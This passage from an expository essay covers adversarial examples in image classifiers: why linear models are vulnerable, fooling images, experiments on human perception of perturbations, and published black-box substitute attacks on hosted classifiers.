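The arithmetic behind the linear case is short. A linear classifier gives each class a score by multiplying every pixel value by a weight for that class and adding up the results, plus a constant. The difference between the scores for "goldfish" and "dog" is the logarithm of the odds that the classifier gives to goldfish over dog. Suppose that a picture has m pixel values and that, for each one, the goldfish weight and the dog weight differ by a on average, ignoring the sign. If every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction favors goldfish, all the small effects add up, and the log-odds rise by

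ε × a × m

Karpathy's pictures have m = 12,288. If a = 0.05 (an assumed figure for illustration) and ε = 1/255 (one step of brightness), the log-odds rise by 12,288 × 0.05 / 255, or about 2.4, which multiplies the odds by about 11. A classifier that had favored dog by 5 to 1 would then favor goldfish by about 2 to 1, although no pixel value had changed by more than one step.

Now suppose that each pixel value moves by the same amount, but up or down at random. Most of the effects cancel, and if the weight differences are of similar size, the log-odds typically move by about

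ε × a × √m

This is about 0.02, which changes the odds by roughly 2%. The aligned change is about 111 times as effective as the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of 12,288.

Imperceptible changes can alter a classification mainly because an image has so many inputs. Karpathy's post gives a toy example with ten inputs, with magnitudes from 1 to 5, and weights of 1 or −1. To raise the probability of the wrong class from 5% to 88%, he had to change every input by 0.5, which would be easy to notice. A photograph has far more inputs, so each one can change far less. The change needed per input keeps falling as the picture gets larger, provided that the weights do not shrink to match.

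This calculation doesn't require a hidden layer, so a model can be vulnerable without being deep. But deep networks are not linear overall, so the calculation alone can't show that they fail for the same reason.

### How different models compared

In his 2015 article, Goodfellow said that he and his colleagues had found adversarial examples for every model they tested, including nearest neighbor, which gives an input the label of the most similar training examples. He added that a deep network with adversarial training was the most resistant model they had studied. The figures below, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, are all for MNIST digits with ε = 0.25. A maxout network is a type of deep network, and a radial basis function (RBF) network is confident only about inputs close to a stored pattern.

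| Model | Errors on adversarial digits | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, ten digits | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Generative model (a deep Boltzmann machine) | 97.5% | not reported |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The RBF network complicates the claim about every model. It got more than half of the digits wrong, but with almost no confidence, so the paper calls such networks "naturally immune". Goodfellow's article defines adversarial examples as inputs that make a classifier wrong with high confidence, and the RBF network resisted them in that sense. But it was not a practical alternative, because RBF networks generalize poorly. When Goodfellow and his co-authors tried to train deeper models of this sort, the ones that resisted attack had high errors even on their training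 data.

The 17.9% figure for the adversarially trained network also calls for some caution, because it measures resistance to the same one-step attack used in training. When the attack succeeded, the network was still very confident in its wrong answer.

Karpathy had guessed that random forests, which combine many decision trees, and other models without usable gradients were also vulnerable, but he knew of no test. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues fooled single decision trees, as well as nearest neighbor models, support vector machines, logistic regression and deep networks. The average total change needed was 1.05% for the trees and 11.5% for the other models, which fits Lipton's point that one switched feature can be enough.

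They also measured how often each model misclassified digits altered to fool other kinds of model. Decision trees did worst, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29%, and deep networks did best, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Deep networks did worse when the team trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits and tested whether examples made for one would fool another of the same kind. The examples succeeded at least 49% of the time for deep networks and over 94% for logistic regression, while support vector machines, trees and nearest neighbor were more resistant. Deep networks were therefore neither unusually weak nor unusually strong, and their rank depended on whether the digits had been altered to fool the same kind of model or a different kind.

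Tabacof and Valle's comparison is harder to interpret. They wrote in their abstract that a shallow classifier seemed more robust than a deep one on the same task, but in their conclusion only that it seemed no more susceptible. Their measurements support the weaker claim. On digits, the perturbations had a standard deviation of about 18 brightness steps for logistic regression and 23 for a deep network, with a lot of variation in both. For a deep network on photographs, it was about 2.

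Tabacof and Valle wondered whether that last number showed a weakness of powerful networks on hard tasks. But each of their photographs had 146,523 pixel values, while each digit had only 784. Multiplying each standard deviation by the square root of the number of pixel values gives the total size of the change, very roughly 510, 640 and 730 steps. By this measure the photographs needed about as much change as the digits, but it was harder to see because it was spread over far more pixels.

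### Whether a shared fault is an excuse

Pointing out that every model has the flaw is a good answer to the charge that deep networks are unusually bad, but not to James's warning about safety. A carmaker who cannot rely on a deep network gains nothing from learning that logistic regression fails too. If anything, the warning then applies to more systems, including the spam filters and fraud detectors that already used simpler models.

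A shared fault can also matter more in one model than in another. Karpathy's linear classifier was too inaccurate for any practical task that depended on recognizing photographs. Deep networks were accurate enough to use, so theirs were the errors people were likely to encounter.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" for a different reason. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can't stay flat around each training picture and still give different pictures different scores, but a network with a hidden layer can. The universal approximation theorem shows that a large enough network of this kind can come as close as desired to any reasonable function, including one that ignores tiny changes, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that function.

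This defends deep networks as a type of model, but it makes the way people train them look worse. A linear classifier fails partly because it can't do much better, while a deep network fails even though better weights may exist. The paper's conclusion is harsher than its remark about critics. There, the paper concedes that "the model families we use are intrinsically flawed" because researchers chose them for being easy to train.

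Later researchers asked whether the fault lies in the classifier. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples are "not bugs" but "features", because networks learn patterns that help to predict labels but that small changes can easily disturb. On this view the network has learned its task correctly, but people wanted it to use other patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied by constructing adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and do not carry such patterns, which shows that at least some adversarial examples are errors of one classifier. The two results are compatible, since Nakkiran showed only that such errors exist, and the transfer found in 2013 still needs an explanation that covers more than one network.

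Shalizi suspected from the start that the effect was not limited to deep networks, but he still calls it the most interesting thing to have come out of the revival of deep learning (*Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, 2018, a page in his online notebook last updated in July 2025).

Deep networks have only partly fulfilled the hope that they would solve the problem because they can at least represent a solution. Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (February 2017) that no defense was yet completely effective, and image classifiers are still not robust in general. Adversarial training remains a leading defense, but it reduces the errors without removing them. It can even help attackers, because *Defense That Attacks* found in 2025 that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks. The 2026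 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* gives a theoretical reason to expect networks to be vulnerable, but its "most" refers to networks with random weights, and trained networks could in principle be different.

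## Evidence that networks do not see as humans do

Many readers instead concluded from the 2013 result that networks must represent pictures differently from people, because a person sees no difference between the original picture and the altered one, but the network changes its answer. Shalizi made this argument in November 2014, in slides he later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. He also suggested an online experiment to find out what adversarial examples look like to people.

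The inference can lead to three conclusions. The weakest is that networks and people make different errors, which the 2013 result shows, since people do not call an altered dog an ostrich. A stronger one is that they use different features (patterns in a picture that favor one label over another). The strongest is that networks do not understand what is in a picture at all. Different errors do not prove either of the stronger conclusions, because two systems can use the same features and still err differently if one gives more weight to a faint pattern.

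### Images that mean nothing to people

In December 2014, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented a result of the opposite kind, which made the inference that networks do not see as humans do look much stronger. It showed that networks label some meaningless pictures, called fooling images, with near certainty. The experiments used a version of AlexNet for photographs and LeNet, a smaller network with an error rate of 0.94%, for MNIST digits.

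An evolutionary algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, produced most of the images. The program keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the result through the network, which outputs a confidence score for each class. The new image replaces the current best image in any class where it scores higher. The program needs only these scores, not the network's weights.

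The team encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel changes independently, which produces something like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small formula computes each pixel's color from its position, which produces stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred recognizable pictures with the indirect encoding, and the team had hoped to get them too.

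| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The static reached 99% confidence on AlexNet for only 45 of the 1,000 classes, far fewer than its later fame suggests. The team also tried gradient ascent, which starts from a nearly blank image and adjusts it in the direction that most increases the network's confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable, but AlexNet labeled them with 99.99% confidence.

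The regular images show some of what the network responds to. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one element. When the team removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, although no real object has so many pairs of ears or rows of buttons. The team concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized patterns rather than the overall structure of an object. This is better evidence than the 2013 result that networks use different features from people, because people can see these patterns and would not accept them as enough to identify the object. But the features are not entirely foreign to people, since orange on blue does have something to do with starfish.

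### Attempts to train the problem away

Nguyen and his co-authors then added a class for fooling images, retrained the network with the old fooling images in that class, and evolved new ones. For digits, this didn't help. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that the network labeled with 99.99% confidence.

For the network trained on photographs, one round of retraining cut the median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when the team gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had learned to detect images made with the indirect encoding, whether or not they showed anything, so the drop in confidence is little evidence that it would resist fooling images made in some other way.

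Like adversarial examples, fooling images carry over between networks to varying degrees. Two copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved for one of them, but both had at least 99% confidence on only about 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to 17% to 21% of the images, still far more than expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

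Nguyen and colleagues suggested that the cause is that the networks are discriminative models, which learn only where to divide one class from another. The region such a model assigns to "lion" can be much larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy, so an image can be deep inside it and look nothing like a lion. They thought a generative model, which also estimates how probable an image is, might be harder to fool because it could discount improbable images, but nobody could yet build a good one for large photographs. The generative model that Goodfellow and his co-authors tested that month did badly on altered digits, but that result does not show how it would handle meaningless images.

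The networks had no "none of these" option and had not been trained to tell objects from non-objects, so one can object that comparing them with people is unfair. This explains why a network gives static some label, but not why it does so with such confidence. It could have assigned low confidence to every class, which the team had considered a possible outcome.

### "Nothing alike"

In their abstract, Nguyen and his co-authors called their finding "a related result" to the 2013 one and presented both as differences between computer and human vision. Wired went further in its article on the fooling images, which said that "Computer vision and human vision are nothing alike." Slate reprinted the article on 6 January 2015 as *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures*. Slate's version does not mention imperceptible changes, so its readers got this conclusion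 from the fooling images alone.

The article calls the images "randomly generated", although they came from thousands of generations of selection, which it describes later. It also points out that a school bus can look like yellow and black bands if you squint, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "nothing alike".

Clune had discussed the work in December at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Montreal, where he met two kinds of reaction. More experienced researchers, who were generally older, might have predicted a different outcome but found the results perfectly understandable. Others, including people who published papers on neural networks, were surprised that such powerful systems could be so plainly wrong. Clune attributed this to a generational shift, in which many newcomers used ready-made networks without building their own. He also warned about misuse,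 for example against face recognition. The experienced group's reaction suggests that the images were mainly a reminder of how classifiers work, and less a discovery about human vision.

### Two sets of boundaries

Shalizi combined the two results more carefully in rough notes that he added to his slides, treating them as two ways in which a network's categories differ from a person's. Either set of categories can be drawn as a map of all possible images, with lines around the regions that get the same label. A perturbation of the 2013 kind moves an image across a line on the network's map but leaves it well inside a region on the person's. A fooling image is outside every region that a person would name, but deep inside one of the network's.

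His conclusion that the human lines are "nothing at all like" the network's is too strong if it refers to the whole map. Networks and people agree about most ordinary photographs, so the lines must match fairly well where those photographs lie. The two papers show that the lines differ elsewhere, including at points extremely close to the photographs.

Goodfellow reached a similar view with a different argument in his 2015 article on misconceptions, where he rejected the idea that nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes. Adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, so if brains made the same kind of mistakes as networks, these images would be optical illusions for us. We see nothing odd in them, so our brains must not share the weakness.

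This clever argument relies on adversarial examples transferring between networks more dependably than they did. The digits altered to fool other networks in 2013 rarely fooled the autoencoder, and nobody concluded that it saw in a fundamentally different way. Goodfellow's best-known example is also a poor test of human vision. He altered a picture of a panda so that a network classified it as a gibbon, but the change is too small to survive in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so anyone who looks at the published picture sees the original panda.

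A bigger gap is that nobody could run the same search on a brain, because it requires a network's weights and nobody has the equivalent for a person. People might therefore have adversarial examples that nobody knows how to find. Shalizi was unsure how to do the experiment on people and joked about replacing the network's confidence with a physiological measure of "bogglement". He thought somebody could in principle evolve images to excite the face-selective cells that neuroscientists had found in macaques, if the monkey would tolerate the apparatus for long enough.

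### Illusions for people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) relied on transfer to get around the gap. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because such perturbations are more likely to fool another system too. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the outer parts of a picture, as the eye does.

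The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations, which changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, were visible, but someone with enough time would still recognize the animal.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but this may have been only because the changes made the pictures harder to recognize. As a control, the team also added each perturbation upside down, which kept its size but removed almost all of its effect on networks. Participants were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. In another test, neither label was right. For example, someone might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups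 of pictures, people chose the targeted label more often than chance.

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper, so the experiment partly corrected his argument. But it didn't test the imperceptible changes that had started the discussion, and participants with unlimited time were generally not fooled. The team could not tell whether people with time to look are more robust or just have different weaknesses.

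Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed both limits. Their first experiment has the same numbers of participants as the 2018 one and appears to use its data. In it, participants' error rates were about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control. In three new experiments, with nearly 400 people in each, participants saw two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. In one of these, a network's perturbation pushed one version toward "cat", for example, and the other toward a different wrong class such as "truck". Participants had to say which looked more like a cat, even if both plainly showed an omelet.

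When the changes were at most 2 brightness steps, about as small as those of 2013, people agreed with the network's choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the team had not used to make the perturbations made the same choice 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the change and was unlikely to be due to chance. People also chose differently between the same two pictures when asked about the other class, so they were not just choosing the cleaner picture.

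Human vision therefore responds to some of the patterns in adversarial perturbations, but so weakly that detecting the response took hundreds of people and an unusual question. When the team showed people single pictures and asked what was in them, they made few errors even at 16 steps. Goodfellow was right that these images are not illusions that make people misname objects, but wrong that people are unaffected by them.

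Veerabadran and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. People learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, use vision for much more than labeling, and represent scenes in three dimensions. The brain also has many feedback connections, which ordinary image classifiers lack.

Researchers have also come closer to the monkey experiment that Shalizi imagined. In 2020 Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate face-selective cells in macaques and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, though the changes were easy to see. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes similar work, in which researchers compute changes on a network and measure their effect on activity in the visual cortex. Because the search still uses a network in place of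 the brain, it can find only weaknesses that the two share.

### Guessing the network's label

The psychologists Zhou and Firestone (2019) also tested whether fooling images are as meaningless as they seem. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures and asked them to guess its answers. Their eight experiments used images from several published attacks, including 48 of Nguyen's regular images. They reported that in most of the experiments, more than 80% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance, and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines label images.

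Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the data and objected to that way of counting. Participants had 48 labels to choose from, and anyone who matched the network on only 2 of the 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would also have counted as agreeing. They calculated the average agreement instead and ran five new experiments. The table gives most of the averages for the original study, followed by two of the new experiments.

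| Study | Images | Choice | Agreement with network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone | Regular fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | The same | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Zhou and Firestone | The same | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Static | Which of 8 images fits the label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
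| Zhou and Firestone | Altered digits | 9 digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Zhou and Firestone | Photographs with a visible patch of noise | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | Ten of the regular fooling images | 4 labels with similar visual features | 28.5% | 25% |
| Dujmović and colleagues | New static images | Which of 3 images fits the label | About chance | 33.3% |

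People can clearly do better than guess on many of these images, so Nguyen and his co-authors were wrong to call them all "totally unrecognizable". But much of people's success comes from obvious clues. The network labelled one image with a glowing orange curve "volcano". Participants could pick that label easily from a random list, but not from one that also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Dujmović and colleagues chose the difficult lists by their own judgment, and anyone can fail if the list is hard enough. Still, the network chose from all 1,000 labels, including those three, and was over 99% confident in "volcano".

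Zhou and Firestone did not expect people to see a gibbon in the altered panda. They thought people's failure to see one might reflect the limits of human eyesight and computer screens rather than a different way of recognizing objects. Dujmović and his colleagues replied that networks also fail on changes anyone can see, such as a new color or an unusual pose, which the limits of eyesight can't explain. Those limits may explain part of the 2013 result, although the small effects at 2 brightness steps suggest that the eye picks up some of the signal.

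### Patterns that predict the label

The human experiments measure how much people respond to the networks' patterns, but not whether the patterns are worth responding to. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, addressed this second point. They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to average zero. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

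E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose that the first average is 0.3 and that an attacker can always move f by 0.5 in either direction. The second average is then −0.2. The feature helps predict the label on ordinary pictures but points to the wrong label once an attacker changes them. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such a feature because the training data contains no pictures changed by an attacker.

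To show that networks use features like these, the team slightly altered each of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 until a network gave it a chosen wrong label. They put the altered pictures in a new training set under the wrong labels, so a picture that anyone would still see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

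To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly when the team had picked the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all dogs. Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The 43.7% is more convincing because traces of visible features could have helped a little with random labels, but with fixed labels, a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would call real dogs cats. The new network must have learned from the perturbations, so these contain information that also predicts the labels of real photographs.

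This is the best evidence that networks and people use different features. It also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will find similar patterns. It does not account for every adversarial example, as Nakkiran's counterexamples show. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation, superposition, in which networks store more features than they have units and the features interfere with each other. Ilyas and colleagues also called the features incomprehensible to humans without testing any humans. Their definition of robustness concerns an attacker's changes and does not mention people, and the later finding of a 52% preference suggests people are not completely blind to these features.

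### Whether robust networks see more like people

If fragile features cause the mismatch, training a network to resist small changes should bring it closer to human vision. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) offers some evidence for this. It reports that when a classifier designed to be robust was attacked with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, the changes that fooled it "not infrequently" altered what people saw as well. The observation was informal, but it would mean that an attacker sometimes has to change what the picture appears to show in order to fool such a network.

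Other researchers have looked for places where the boundaries of networks and people coincide. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), they generated images near the boundaries between a network's classes and used them to steer individual people toward one label or another. The steering didn't always work, and it worked best for pairs such as frog and turtle or crab and insect. Shalizi's two sets of lines must therefore run close together in some places.

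The most demanding test so far comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026). The team took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed. One network might label an image a lion and another a race car. To avoid meaningless static, the team searched only among images that a separate image-generating network could produce. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

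People mostly agreed with each other. The majority choice of the other participants predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while each network predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The average for the four networks had to be about 50%, because whenever two networks disagreed and the viewer had to side with one of them, exactly one was right. But a network that categorized pictures as people do would have scored far above the others, and none did.

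A better measure comes from 17 robust networks that the team had not used to make the images. On average, these agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The team selected these images because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Even so, the results from Reznik and colleagues make it hard to argue that networks differ from people only in their resistance to small changes.

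### Artifacts and understanding

A feature isn't wrong just because networks use it and humans don't. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020), a philosopher at the University of Houston, related this to an old problem. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that date fits both "green" and "grue", so we can't tell from the observations alone which color to expect later. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has given people a sense of similarity that favors useful properties such as green. Buckner asked whether networks might have found other useful properties that evolution never equipped us to notice.

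He warned against assuming so just because the features predict labels. Besides signal and noise there are artifacts, by which he meant patterns that the processing itself creates, rather than by-products of a search or a training run. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where a light is, but it is not part of the scene. Similarly, when someone approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot shows where the jump is, but the sum has the wrong value there. The features that Ilyas and his co-authors found could also be artifacts, and accuracy on ordinary photographs can't show whether they are.

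Buckner proposed checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes the thing it is supposed to represent. Transfer between networks seems to be a weak check of the first kind, because the networks often share their training data and much of their design. The human visual system is much more independent, so people's slight preference for the network's choice is some evidence that at least part of what networks detect isn't an artifact of their own processing.

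None of this is evidence that networks have no understanding. Optical illusions fool people, and nobody infers that people don't understand what they are looking at. Zhou and Firestone added that a person can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing that it is one, while a classifier can only give the label that fits best. This is a fair defense of a network that calls yellow and black stripes a school bus, but it doesn't work for the imperceptible changes of 2013, because a slightly altered picture of a dog still looks more like a dog than an ostrich.

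Those errors show that the network lacks something people have, but that could be stability rather than understanding. The experiments support the conclusion that networks and people make different errors. They also support a qualified version of the claim about features, that the two share some features but give them very different weight. Whether a classifier understands anything depends on what else one expects understanding to include, and a test of labels alone can't settle that.

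## A security threat, and whether the attacker needs the model

Whether a classifier understands pictures matters little to someone who has to protect one. They need to know whether anyone can make it fail on purpose and profit from the failure. An error becomes a vulnerability when three premises hold:

1. Someone gains if the classifier makes the error.
2. That person has enough access to the model, or knows enough about it, to find an input that causes the error.
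3. That person has a route to the system, meaning a way to get the input in front of it in a form that still works.

Spammers satisfy all three conditions. They earn money from messages that get through, they can open an e-mail account to see which messages reach the inbox, and anybody can send an e-mail. Szegedy and colleagues had established much less in 2013. They had full access to their networks and fed the altered images straight into them, and nobody gained anything from having images misclassified as ostriches.

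### The warnings of 2015

Early warnings mostly described who would gain. Clune gave several examples in *Teaching Computers with Illusions* (Communications of the ACM, 2015). A pornography company could make advertisements with nudity that Google's image filters classify as rabbits. A terrorist group could hide text in images that a filter classifies as flowers. A known terrorist could wear a transparent plastic mask printed with static that people can't see, and a face recognition system would identify the wearer as a security agent. A Cornell University press release on the same research, *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns* (2015), suggested that a face recognition system might accept an abstract image as an authorized visitor. ScienceBlog reported that Clune's co-author Yosinski said malicious web pages might use fake images to get past "safe search" filters.

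Karpathy made a similar point in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*. He wrote that an attacker could make an image on their own computer and upload it to a service, where it would have "a non-zero probability" of fooling the service's model and getting past a filter for racy pictures.

These scenarios show convincingly what an attacker could gain, but they largely assume that the attacker has access to the model and a way to get the image to it. Clune and Karpathy had some reason to think attackers could manage without the service's own model, since both knew that images made for one network often fool another. But neither had tried this on anyone else's system. Delivering the image is easy with an uploaded file, which reaches the filter exactly as the attacker made it. It is much harder with the mask, which has to work through a camera while the wearer moves and the light changes.

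The filter scenarios also didn't match Clune's own experiments. His team had made meaningless fooling images, but an advertiser needs a picture that customers recognize and the filter does not.

### Threat models before deep learning

Security researchers had studied attackers for years. In March 2016, the Popular Science article *Fooling the machine* reported that attackers had long used such techniques against spam filters. Doug Tygar, a Berkeley professor who had studied the subject for ten years, told the magazine that the attack had moved from simpler models to deep networks.

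Malware researchers had also tried attacks with limited access to the model. Srndic and a colleague trained a substitute for a classifier that detects malicious PDF files, and used it to find files that would get past the real one. Xu and colleagues changed malware at random and kept the variants that a detector scored as least suspicious. They got 500 working variants in six days, but concluded that the method needed too many queries to use on a remote system.

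Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues brought this way of thinking to deep networks in November 2015, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They listed people who would gain from fooling a network, such as spammers and people trying to get inappropriate pictures past a filter, and described a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign. They also classified attackers by what they want and what they know.

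An attacker may want to lower the network's confidence, cause any wrong label, produce some input that gets a chosen label, or make a particular input get a chosen label. The altered images that a network labelled as ostriches in 2013 achieve the fourth goal, which is the most demanding. A fooling image achieves the third goal but not the fourth, since it gets a chosen label without starting from a real picture.

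The paper lists five levels of knowledge, roughly from the strongest attacker to the weakest.

| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | The data, the training method, the network's design and its weights |
| Architecture | The design and the weights |
| Training data | Data from the same source, but not the design or the weights |
| Oracle | The network's answers to inputs that the attacker chooses |
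| Samples | Inputs and answers that the attacker did not choose |

The last two levels have counterparts in cryptography. An attacker with an oracle is like a code breaker who can have any message encrypted and study the result, while an attacker with only samples is like one who has to work with whatever messages are available.

Papernot and colleagues asked how little an attacker needs to know, but their attack required the network's weights. It calculates how each of the network's outputs responds to each pixel, finds the pixels that raise the score of the chosen class and lower the others, and changes those pixels a lot. On MNIST digits it produced the chosen label 97.10% of the time, changing about 4% of the pixels on average, in less than a second per digit. These results don't show what an attacker could do by only querying the network. Their classification of attackers also assumes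 that the attacker can give the altered input directly to the network, which is true of an uploaded picture but not of a stop sign, which reaches the network through a camera.

### Lipton's objection and two answers

In his KDnuggets article of January 2015, Lipton had argued that optimizing an image for misclassification requires access to the model, which an attacker will not always have. A spammer, for example, may be able to send e-mails and see which ones Google's filter marks as spam, but is unlikely to get hold of the filter.

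This was a fair description of the 2013 method, which requires the model's weights. Goodfellow answered later in 2015 that attackers don't need the target's weights, because they can train their own model and rely on transfer. His theory of why this should work appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which argued that the direction of a perturbation matters, rather than the exact point it reaches. If two models learn similar weights from similar data, a direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in the other.

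The experiments behind this answer had mostly used small networks and small images, and the 2013 transfer rates varied widely. The attacker would also need labeled examples of the same task to train a model. A spammer can collect spam, but someone attacking a bank's fraud detector would have trouble getting the bank's records.

In 2015, Karpathy suggested a different answer that doesn't rely on transfer. If a service reports its score for each class, an attacker can change each pixel value in turn and see how the score changes, which gives an estimate of the slopes they could otherwise calculate from the weights. Nguyen and his co-authors had already evolved fooling images using only scores. But for a color picture of 227 by 227 pixels, Karpathy's method takes about 155,000 queries to estimate the slopes once, and a service can defeat it by reporting only the winning label. *Practical Black-box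 Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) later used estimated slopes successfully against classifiers hosted by the company Clarifai.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot's group tested the access premise in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), first posted that February. The attacker in this paper sees only the label that the target gives to each input. The principle is to let the target teach the attacker's model:

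1. Collect a small number of inputs of the right kind, such as 100 handwritten digits.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute network on these inputs and labels.
4. Make a new input from each old one by moving it a short way in a direction to which the substitute is sensitive.
5. Have the target label the new inputs, train the substitute again on the larger set, and repeat.
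6. Make adversarial examples for the substitute, whose weights the attacker knows, and send them to the target.

The fourth step is the main invention. For an input x that the target has labeled l, the new input is

x + λ · sgn(slope of the substitute's score for l at x)

where sgn keeps only the sign of the slope at each pixel, and λ is 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The new inputs explore places where the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's labels there tell the attacker where its boundaries are. Random pictures would use up far more queries to learn the same thing.

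Each round doubles the number of labeled inputs. An attacker who starts with n inputs has made n × 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds, so starting with 100 digits takes 6,400 queries over six rounds. The team also tried a version that needs fewer queries, in which the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 inputs a round. Six rounds then take 100 × 8 + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries. To avoid notice, an attacker could divide these queries among several accounts.

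The substitute doesn't have to be a good classifier. In the attack on MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted deep networks for its users, one substitute started from 150 digits in the MNIST test set and got 81.20% of ordinary digits right. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits made with it. Another substitute, which started from 100 digits that the team drew on a laptop trackpad, got only 67.00% right, but the network still misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits made with that one. The 6,400 queries that the paper mentions were for the hand-drawn set; by the same formula, the MNIST run needed 9,600. The hand-drawn result is more telling because that attacker had no digits from MetaMind's training data or any related collection.

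The team changed each pixel by up to 0.3, or 30% of the brightness range. People can still read such digits, but they can see the change. Its size alone does not explain the errors, since the 2013 classifiers cited above had misclassified at most 16% of digits with random noise of about that size. But the attacker had little control over which error occurred. As the changes grew, MetaMind's network classified most digits as a 4 or an 8.

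In a May 2016 follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers on Amazon's and Google's machine learning services in the same way, using deep networks and logistic regression as substitutes. The table shows how often each target misclassified the altered digits.

| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic regression |
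|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (cheaper version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The best-known figures, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from only 800 queries. Amazon's documentation showed that its model was itself a logistic regression, a type of model that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already found to be very easy to fool. The team never found out what kind of model Google used.

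### What the team had attacked

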